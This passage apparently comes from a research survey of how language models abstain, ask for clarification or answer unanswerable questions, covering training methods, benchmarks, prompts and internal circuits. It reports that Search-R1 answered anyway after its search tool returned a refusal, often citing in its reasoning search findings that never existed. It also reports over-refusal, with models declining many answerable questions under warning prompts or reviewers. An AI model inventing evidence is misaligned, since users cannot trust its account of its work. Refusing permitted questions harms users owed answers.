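GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, so it reinforces a redundant question as much as a useful one in the same conversation. This may be why it did worse on longer cases. BACE's lead over imitation in the last column is about four of 48 conversations. BACE's main advantage is that it can learn from whether the final choice was right, while imitation needs a program that can already identify the best action at every turn.

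The game is easier than most real conversations. In over 99% of decisions, the trained chooser followed the simple rule of asking while more than one item remained. The assistant received the list of candidates without having to work it out, and the list contained a single item whenever the request was clear. The simulated customer always gave exact replies.

A policy trained with one penalty for asking questions may not suit every product. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) instead states the penalties in the prompt, one for asking a question and another for giving several answers at once. After training, Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, responded to these penalties but still often missed the best action. Stating the penalties was not enough for Gemini-2.5, which did not have this training. It asked more questions when the penalty for asking rose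 and ignored the penalty for giving several answers.

### Rewarding a model for naming what is missing

Some questions have a clear meaning but no answer, because a necessary fact is missing or a premise is false. In an example from *Abstain-R1*, the task is to find x² + y, but the maths problem defines only x. A useful reply would say that y is undefined.

Abstain-R1 is a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to add such an explanation, or a question about the missing fact, after its boxed "I don't know". Training had two stages. The model first imitated 4,600 examples written by DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. Reinforcement learning then used a mixture in which about 30% of the questions were unanswerable. Besides a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

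| Reply | Question has an answer | Question is unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", with a wrong explanation | −1 | 0.3 |

A small language model checks each explanation against a reference.

This reward differs from the usual penalty rule because declining an answerable question scores worse than answering it wrongly. When a model is certain that a question has an answer, it should therefore guess, even if it has no idea what the answer is. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of solving an answerable question and an 80% chance of identifying the problem with an unanswerable one. Abstaining then gives a higher expected score only if the model's estimated probability that the question is unanswerable is above about 64%. The reward trains the model to find faults in questions,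 not to abstain when it lacks the knowledge to answer.

The table shows results on a test of about 2,900 questions. The first two columns of figures cover answerable questions, and the last two cover unanswerable ones.

| Model | Right | Declined an answerable question | Declined an unanswerable one | Also named the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 3B model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
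| Original, with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Imitation stage only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6% | 8.5% | 52.2% | 46.5% |

Abstain-R1 named the problem more often than DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model. But the model Abstain-R1 was trained from showed much of the same ability without that training when its prompt included five examples, only one of them unanswerable.

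The paper concludes that the method preserves performance on answerable questions, since accuracy rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. The model trained without unanswerable questions is a better comparison, because it shows what the same kind of training can achieve when abstention isn't a goal. Per 100 answerable questions, Abstain-R1 gives about 10 fewer right answers and 10 fewer wrong answers than that model, and declines 20 more. The two therefore score almost equally on these questions when the penalty for a wrong answer is λ = 1, and Abstain-R1 is far better on unanswerable ones. With a penalty near 0, the lost right answers would matter more.

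The −1 penalty for declining an answerable question limits how often the model does so. Without this penalty, the model declined 82.4% of unanswerable questions but also 36.2% of answerable ones, and its accuracy fell to 46.1%. Removing the reward for explanations had a smaller effect. The share of unanswerable questions in which the model named the problem fell from 55.1% to 50.2%. The model learned most of this skill by imitation in the first training stage. A model that skipped that stage declined 65.1% of unanswerable questions but named the problem in only 8.5%.

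The test ends when the model identifies the problem. It doesn't show whether the model would answer the question correctly once the user supplied the missing fact, even though that is the main reason to ask for it.

### What rewording a question achieves

A rephrase request helps only if the new wording supplies what was missing, and users may just repeat themselves. In *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024), a month-long study in people's homes, participants most often dealt with errors by repeating themselves, which they did 373 times. The assistant tried to repair only 29 of 632 errors. These conversations were spoken, so repeating could fix a misheard word, but repeating a typed question gives a language model no new information.

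Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, measured how rarely it helps to ask a model to answer again. He collected 81 cases in which Qwen2.5-7B answered a trivia question wrongly and was still wrong when the user asked again.

| Next step | Cases corrected |
|---|---|
| Keep asking, up to the fifth turn | 2 of 81 |
| Put the question in a new chat | 0 of 81 |
| Offer the option to abstain | 0 of 81 |
| State the right answer, in various wordings | 75–95% |

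When given the option to abstain, the model did so in 94% of these cases, which kept most of the errors from reaching the user. But it also abstained on 62% of the questions it had been answering correctly. In repeat experiments on four models, each message that didn't contain an answer corrected fewer than 15% of such errors by the main scoring method. When given one sentence from a search, the models corrected 67% to 76% of the errors if the sentence included the answer and at most 12% if it didn't.

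Tran also tried 27 everyday wordings of the follow-up messages, such as "please answer again", and found the same pattern, but he never reworded the original question. His results show that repeating a question rarely fixes a factual error, but leave open whether a clearer version of the question would. Retrying was more useful in the logic puzzles that Mohamadi and colleagues studied, where each attempt could follow different reasoning.

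Varshney and Baral (2023), in *Post-Abstention*, did test new wordings of the question itself. Their system first withholds low-confidence answers, then tries those questions again and answers if its confidence now passes the threshold. They compared three kinds of second attempt:

- **Paraphrases.** Another model writes ten versions of the question, and the system averages its confidence in each answer across them.
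- **Re-examination.** A separately trained model scores the system's ten best answers and may pick a different one.
- **A person's choice.** When re-examination passes the threshold, the system shows two answers and a person picks one.

A second attempt always raises coverage, so Varshney and Baral compared its risk with the original system's at the same coverage. They then added up the improvements at thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02. The last column shows this total divided by the number of thresholds and datasets.

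| Second attempt | Total over 11 datasets | Average reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 84.5 | 0.15 points |
| Re-examination | 129.3 | 0.23 points |
| A person's choice | 337.8 | 0.60 points |

These effects are all small. Paraphrasing helped most on some unfamiliar datasets, did almost nothing on the one the system had trained on, and made results slightly worse on two datasets. The figure for a person's choice assumes that the person always picks the right answer when it is there, but people in Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme's study often didn't. Varshney and Baral chose a model with only 11 million parameters to leave room for improvement. Today's models are much less sensitive to wording, so paraphrases might help them even less.

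A model can also reword the question before it answers. *Rephrase and Respond* (2023) does this in one prompt, such as "Reword and elaborate on the inquiry, then provide an answer", and reports better performance. The rewording is meant to put the question into a form that suits the model. But unless the user confirms the new wording, the model can only guess at missing information. It might turn the *Jungle Book* question into one about the 2016 film and answer that clearly, even though the user meant the older film.

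Rewording can also help a model decide whether to answer. *Just rephrase it!* (2024) has a model reword a question several ways and estimates the model's uncertainty from its answers. This works with commercial models whose internals are hidden, and an application could apply a threshold to the estimate to decide whether to answer.

### The missing rephrase action

The payoff rule shows why a bare rephrase request is usually a weak choice. Suppose the user's new wording settles the reading with probability r, and the model abstains if it doesn't. The expected score is

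r × [(1 + λ)a − λ] − k

With λ = 1, k = 0.2 and a = 0.9, this is 0.8r − 0.2. The request beats abstaining if the new wording works more than a quarter of the time, but it matches the 0.6 from a specific question only if the new wording always works. Rephrasing also takes more effort than picking one of two options, so k is probably higher for a rephrase request. A rephrase request makes most sense when the message is garbled or has too many possible meanings to cover in a short question.

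Very little research trains a language model to ask the user to rephrase. In the systems by den Hengst and colleagues and in *DialPort*, a rule triggers a fixed reply. Tang, Baan and their colleagues let the model answer, clarify or abstain. Khebour and Krishnaswamy reward questions about particular attributes, and *Abstain-R1* rewards the model for naming what is missing. None of them includes a separate action that only asks the user to rephrase.

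Training a model to ask for a rephrase would require realistic data on what users write after such a request. Researchers can simulate the reply to a specific clarifying question because datasets like AmbigQA list the possible readings. It would be harder to simulate a user who has to reword a question without knowing what was unclear. If the simulated user always produced a clear new question, the model would learn to ask for a rephrase far too often.

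## How current models abstain, and why they often fail to

Researchers have so far tested most methods on small open models, often ones they trained for the purpose. Most people use models as developers release them, and those models often answer questions they should decline, sometimes after producing reasoning that identifies missing information.

### How researchers test abstention

A test of abstention needs both answerable and unanswerable questions, and the two kinds should look alike, as they do in CoCoNot's contrast set. In *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024) built such a test, Abstain-QA, with 2,900 multiple-choice questions. Each question has five options, including "I Don't Know/None of the Above". In half of the questions, they replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, so "I Don't Know/None of the Above" is the only correct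 option.

A model may pick that option either because it can't answer the question or because it can but the correct answer isn't listed. Printing the option also reminds the model that it may decline, a reminder that real users seldom give.

He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, therefore give models only a photograph and a question. They also checked whether older visual tests contain cues that reveal which questions are unanswerable. In one part of TUBench, the designers had made questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells, and a classifier that saw the image but not the question could spot these items more than 99% of the time. On He and Chen's own test, VAD-R, similar classifiers did no better than chance. However, when people audited 100 of the test items, they found only 93 labeled correctly.

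Most researchers have another language model judge whether a free-text reply counts as an abstention. Jain and colleagues' judge sometimes misclassified qualified answers. A judge like this is accurate enough to detect a jump in abstention from 5% to 40%, but a difference of two or three points between models could come from how it classifies qualified answers.

The broadest test is *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which ran 20 models on 20 datasets. These include questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises and outdated information. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Fine-tuning a model to reason made its abstention 24% worse on average, and abstention worsened even in maths and science, which such training concentrates on.

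*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) suggests that models fail to abstain partly because of right-or-wrong grading, since some developers use GSM8K as a training reward as well as a test. *Abstain-R1* criticizes reinforcement fine-tuning in general for the same reason. But the models in AbstentionBench date from 2025 or earlier, and some developers now train for abstention directly.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about 3% of the reinforcement-learning mixture for Beam, a model from November 2026, teaches it to answer factual questions only when it knows the answer. To collect examples, the developer sampled an earlier version of the model 16 times per question at six levels of reasoning effort. It kept abstentions only from questions that the model never answered correctly and mostly abstained on, and right answers only from questions that the model never answered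 wrongly and mostly answered correctly. This excludes questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, which should avoid some of the contradictory labels that Zhu and colleagues blamed for over-refusal.

### A factual test that penalises wrong answers

The Beam report gives accuracy, wrong answers and abstentions separately on AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions on business, the humanities, science, health, law and software. The test's main index penalises a wrong answer but not an abstention (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The prompt, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces, tells the model to be clear if it doesn't know, since "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer", but doesn't state how much better.

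The test's hallucination rate is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to get right:

wrong / (wrong + declined)

Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 20 wrong and declines 30. Its hallucination rate on this definition is 40%, although only 20% of its replies are wrong. If the developer then teaches it the answers to 20 of the questions it declined, it gets 70 right and 20 wrong and declines 10. Its hallucination rate rises to 67%, even though it makes the same number of mistakes and is more useful. Anyone comparing models by this rate also needs to know how many questions each model got right, got wrong and declined.

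### Prompts that warn against errors

The easiest way to get a model to abstain more often is to ask it to. Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues compared a standard prompt with one that mentions the harm a wrong answer could do and one that puts the model under heavier pressure. These are GPT-4 Turbo's results on the 900 Abstain-QA questions about Carnatic music, the classical music of southern India.

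| Prompt | Right, answerable questions | Declined, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.0% | 32.8% |
| Warning | 42.6% | 50.8% |
| Stronger warning | 38.4% | 62.2% |

Two of the same researchers later tested more recent models on a visual benchmark, MM-AQA, in *Knowing When Not to Answer: Evaluating Abstention in Multimodal Reasoning Systems* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026). To build it, the team took answerable questions about images and documents and spoiled the evidence for about half of them, for example by masking part of a diagram or adding a caption that contradicts it. The table covers the 553 questions on science, engineering and medicine. In the last row, a second agent reviews each answer and can replace it with "I don't know".

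| Set-up | GPT-5: right, answerable | GPT-5: declined, unanswerable | Claude Sonnet 4.5: right, answerable | Claude Sonnet 4.5: declined, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 68.3% | 4.9% | 60.7% | 1.2% |
| Strong warning | 61.8% | 37.2% | 59.7% | 41.7% |
| Standard prompt, with a reviewer | 53.6% | 61.7% | 38.2% | 82.9% |

The warning lowered Claude's accuracy on the answerable questions by only one point, but the published rates imply that Claude with a reviewer declined about half of the questions it should have answered. No set-up scored above 65% on both kinds of question.

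A prompt can also state the stakes in numbers, as Kalai and colleagues proposed. *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026), a study of memory in models that read images, adds one of two scoring rules to each question:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstain | Stated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rule | +3 | −1 | 0 | 25% |
| Second rule | +1 | −4 | 0 | 80% |

Both thresholds follow from Chow's rule, with λ at 1/3 and 4. For the questions a model answered under the first rule, the study then compares its accuracy on those it still answers under the second with its accuracy on those it now declines. This is a good check because a model that declined more questions at random would show no such gap in accuracy. However, the study counts a reply as an abstention if it is badly formatted or runs out of tokens, and either can happen without the model having assessed whether to answer.

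### When a search tool returns no results

Many current systems search before they answer, and ordinary search tools always return something. If the collection doesn't contain the answer, the model gets irrelevant passages that look just like the results of a successful search. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, asked what happens if the tool reports that it found nothing.

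They used 557 questions and a keyword search over 21 million Wikipedia passages. Each question ran twice, once with the full collection and once after they had removed every passage that contained the answer. In the second case the tool returned one of five messages. Nothing in the tool's description had told the models to expect them. The table shows how often the models then abstained, first as an average over Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, then for Haiku alone. (The paper calls the first set averages over two agents, but the numbers match three.)

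| What the tool returned | Three-agent average | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages, as usual | 24.4% | 28.2% |
| The same passages with a low-confidence warning | 29.2% | 29.4% |
| An empty list | 79.4% | 48.5% |
| A bare code meaning "no result" | 79.5% | 49.7% |
| The code and an explanation | 83.7% | 57.3% |
| The explanation and a directive | 92.5% | 80.7% |

The directive suggests trying another query or answering "unknown". The soft warning had almost no effect, presumably because the model could still draw on the passages. With the ordinary tool, 65% of the wrong answers copied words from an irrelevant passage.

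Stronger models responded differently. The next table averages results across the two question sets, again with the answer missing from the collection. "Instruction" means the tool behaved as usual, but the system prompt told the model to answer "unknown" when it lacked supporting evidence. "Refusal" means the code and explanation.

| Agent | Abstained, ordinary tool | Abstained, instruction | Abstained, refusal | Wrong, ordinary tool | Wrong, refusal |
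|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 19% | 94% | 82% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 42% | over 99% | 62% | under 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% | 50% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% | 41% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% | 51% | 47% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | – | 1% | 96% | 94% |

Training rewarded Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model, only when its answer exactly matched the right one, so it never received a reward for answering "unknown". When the search tool returned a refusal, the model searched more and then answered anyway. In 72% of the wrong answers it gave after a refusal, its reasoning included a finding that no search had returned.

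Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 had a better reason for ignoring the refusal, since they often knew the answer already. After a refusal, they answered 39% of the questions correctly from memory and 43% incorrectly. At λ = 1, that scores only slightly worse than abstaining every time, and the true score may be positive because string matching marks some right answers as wrong. I would call this a failure to abstain only if the operator needs every answer to rest on a document, as a law firm or a hospital might.

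The instruction in the system prompt changed these two models' behavior more than the refusal did, but for Opus the extra abstentions mostly replaced right answers. Opus's wrong answers fell by 4 points and its right answers by about 16, so the instruction is worthwhile only if λ is above about 4. Sonnet's wrong answers fell by 6 points and its right answers by 3, so for Sonnet the instruction is worthwhile once λ is above about 0.5.

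All of these refusals came from an oracle that was told when the answer was missing. Accuracy on answerable questions stayed the same only because the oracle never refused on them. A real tool has to predict when the answer is missing. Chandradevan and colleagues built a simple predictor from the search scores and allowed it to refuse wrongly on 5% of answerable questions. It detected 16% of the missing answers in one question set and 37% in the other, and Qwen3-8B's abstention rate rose only to about 26% in each. A language-model judge detected 61% and 71%, but it also refused on 28% and 36% of the answerable questions, which a model that follows the tool would then leave unanswered.

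### Noticing a problem without acting on it

Models are much better at spotting a bad question when asked to look for one. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, of which 575 were ambiguous. A question like "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because the answer differs for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked the questions themselves, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding retrieved passages made the answers more accurate and clarifying questions even rarer.

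The gap is real but probably smaller than those figures suggest. Several models also called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous, so some of their success came from overusing that label. The ordinary prompt also told them to answer, which discourages asking. And the models were fairly old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the newest.

The visual test by He and Chen shows the same pattern and makes both kinds of error visible. Its averages cover eight open and three commercial models.

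| Models | Task | Declined or flagged, unanswerable | Answered or accepted, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Answer the question | 11.4% | 100% |
| Open | Judge whether it is answerable | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| Commercial | Answer the question | 16.3% | 98.0% |
| Commercial | Judge whether it is answerable | 94.9% | 68.4% |

When asked to judge whether a question was answerable, the commercial models rejected nearly a third of the answerable ones. Their overall accuracy still rose from 57% to 82%, so the prompt brought out some ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. A developer who ran this check before answering every question would have to accept that the model would refuse many answerable questions.

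Reasoning models offer a more direct view, because they sometimes write down the problem and then ignore it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that they have an internal sense of whether a problem is solvable but don't express it by abstaining. Gu and colleagues split the failure into two parts:

share declined = share noticed × share declined once noticed

A language-model judge classifies whether the tested model noticed the missing fact, based on its reasoning. Five people checked 200 of the abstentions and found that the model had noticed the missing fact in all of them, which supports treating abstentions as a subset of the noticed cases. The table shows the split for the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from the earlier section on refusal tags.

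| Method | Noticed | Declined once noticed | Declined overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.3% | 41.1% | 18.6% |
| Prompt to check for missing information | 56.5% | 93.3% | 52.7% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 81.4% | 52.7% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 99.8% | 88.5% |

The prompt and ordinary reinforcement learning reached the same overall rate, but the prompt mostly made the model act on what it detected, while reinforcement learning also improved detection. Acting on everything it already detected could have raised the original model's rate to at most 45.3%, so more than half of Judge-Then-Solve's gain depended on better detection.

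A doubt in a model's reasoning is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model may raise many doubts and reasonably dismiss most of them. It would help to know how often the same model raises such doubts about complete questions.

Training on incomplete questions did not visibly harm performance on hard maths problems. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the DeepSeek model solved 77.8% of 450 Omni-MATH problems within eight attempts, up from 76.7%. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 86.4% to 86.9%, and its average solution shrank from 44,000 tokens to 34,800.

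### Where the decision forms inside the network

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* looks for the parts of a network that produce the choice. It covers ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. The measure is a margin, taken just before the model writes its first token:

Δ = highest score of any answering token − highest score of any abstaining token

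A positive margin Δ indicates that the model is about to answer. The sign of Δ matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. Unanswerable questions usually had lower margins than answerable ones, but their margins were often still above zero.

The margin is approximately the sum of contributions from the network's attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and its MLP blocks, which process each position separately. To find which of these components matter, the researchers gave each one an adjustable setting between off and on. They tuned the settings to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then pushed all the settings towards on and, separately, towards off. The components whose settings resisted the push form the circuit, which contains 5.2% of all components in the median model.

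Components that favour answering tended to come earlier in the network than those that favour abstaining. In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B still had a margin of +3.25 in favour of answering an unanswerable question after the later components pushed towards abstaining, so it answered. The paper describes this push as a correction that comes too late and is too weak.

The researchers tested that account by amplifying each group of components up to threefold.

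| Change | Declined, answerable questions | Answered, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Amplify the answering components | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Amplify the abstaining components | 41.5% | 19.7% |

Both changes altered the models' behaviour, but neither made them better at judging when to abstain, because each removed about as many errors of one kind as it added of the other. At much higher settings, amplifying the answering components tenfold almost eliminated wrongful abstentions, but amplifying the abstaining components a thousandfold still left many wrongful answers.

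Removing the answering components made the models answer more, which doesn't fit the simple story of two opposing forces. The way the procedure sorts components probably explains this. It puts a component in the answering group if the component favours answering more strongly on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, so the group also carries much of the information that distinguishes the two. Removing the group lowered the average AUROC of the margin by 0.17.

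Training a small classifier on the separate contributions of the circuit's components worked better than amplifying the circuit. The classifier made the right choice 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. It cut wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%, and the accuracy figures imply that wrongful answers also fell, to roughly 25%. The same classifier trained on randomly chosen components outside the circuit reached only 69.4%. The gain also held on two new question sets and in two larger models. However, these tests cover only unanswerable questions, not answerable ones that the model gets wrong.

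### Whether the reasons for declining share a mechanism

Itai and colleagues intervened with directions instead of components. Adding the ambiguity direction to Qwen3-4B could turn a wrong guess into a useful question. The model originally answered 1940 when asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance. With the direction added, it asked which bill the user meant. But for each of the three reasons for abstaining they studied, adding the corresponding direction also made the model decline more answerable questions. Random directions of the same size had no clear effect.

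The directions for unknown facts and harmful requests were the most similar (0.19), followed by those for ambiguity and unknown facts (0.16) and those for ambiguity and harmful requests (0.09). The interventions were consistent with this ranking. Subtracting the ambiguity direction made the model less likely to decline questions about unknown facts but barely affected its refusals of harmful requests. Changing either of the other two directions affected all three kinds of declining.

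Itai and colleagues also summarise a 2026 study of three other models, in which Son and colleagues found that refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety share a dominant component and separate mainly in the late layers. The mechanism therefore appears to be partly shared, with ambiguity the most separate of the three reasons for abstaining. That would explain why a model can be strict about safety but hardly ever ask what the user meant.

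Training data can also change how often a model abstains. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, estimated which fine-tuning examples most affect whether a model abstains, then rewrote the responses in 2.5% of the data. Replacing those responses with abstentions made four small models decline more unanswerable questions, and replacing them with answers made the models decline fewer. Deleting the same examples or counting them twice had weak and inconsistent effects. The researchers saw a similar contrast for safety refusals.

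### Rep2Act and the answer-or-abstain token

He and Chen's method, Rep2Act, trains a model to turn information in its internal activations into an explicit action. They first found that a single direction in a late layer of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.90, even while the model was simply answering.

Simply pushing those activations further towards the pattern seen when the model judges answerability barely helped. It raised the share of correct decisions from 76.7% to 77.3% in a model that already wrote a decision token. Rep2Act trains the token itself. Before it reasons or answers, the model emits A for answerable or U for unanswerable, and the choice combines two estimates:

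P(A) = 0.5 × P(A from the activations) + 0.5 × P(A from the token scores)

The software inserts A if the result is at least 0.5 and U otherwise. If the activations give 0.3 and the token scores give 0.6, the result is 0.45, so the model abstains and explains what the image doesn't show.

Besides ordinary fine-tuning and a classifier for the activations, training uses two extra losses. The first is

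max(0, γ − s × (z_A − z_U))

where z_A and z_U are the scores of the two tokens, s is 1 for an answerable question and −1 for an unanswerable one, and γ is the lead that the right token must have before the loss reaches zero. The second loss compares the reference reply after the right token with the same reply after the wrong one, and trains the model to find it more probable after the right one. This stops the text from contradicting the token. The table shows the 3-billion-parameter model on VAD-R's 300 test questions.

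| Training | Right decision | Text matches the token |
|---|---|---|
| Neither extra loss | 73.0% | 95.7% |
| First loss only | 78.3% | 89.0% |
| Second loss only | 78.0% | 99.7% |
| Both | 86.3% | 99.3% |

Without Rep2Act, the model made the right decision on 56.7% of the questions, little better than always answering. A 7-billion-parameter version improved from 59.3% to 88.7% with Rep2Act.

The improvement came with some over-refusal. Half of the test questions are answerable, and the smaller model's precision and recall imply that it made about as many errors on these as on the unanswerable ones, so it declined about 14% of the questions it should have answered. Its scores on three standard visual tests fell by only less than 0.4 points, so the over-refusal seems to be concentrated on questions like those in VAD-R, which He and Chen selected because the wording gives no hint of whether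 they are answerable.

Rep2Act also transferred poorly to other sets of unanswerable questions. The 3-billion-parameter model made the right decision 56.8% of the time on TUBench, up from 53.3%, and 55.4% of the time on UNK-VQA, up from 50.6%.
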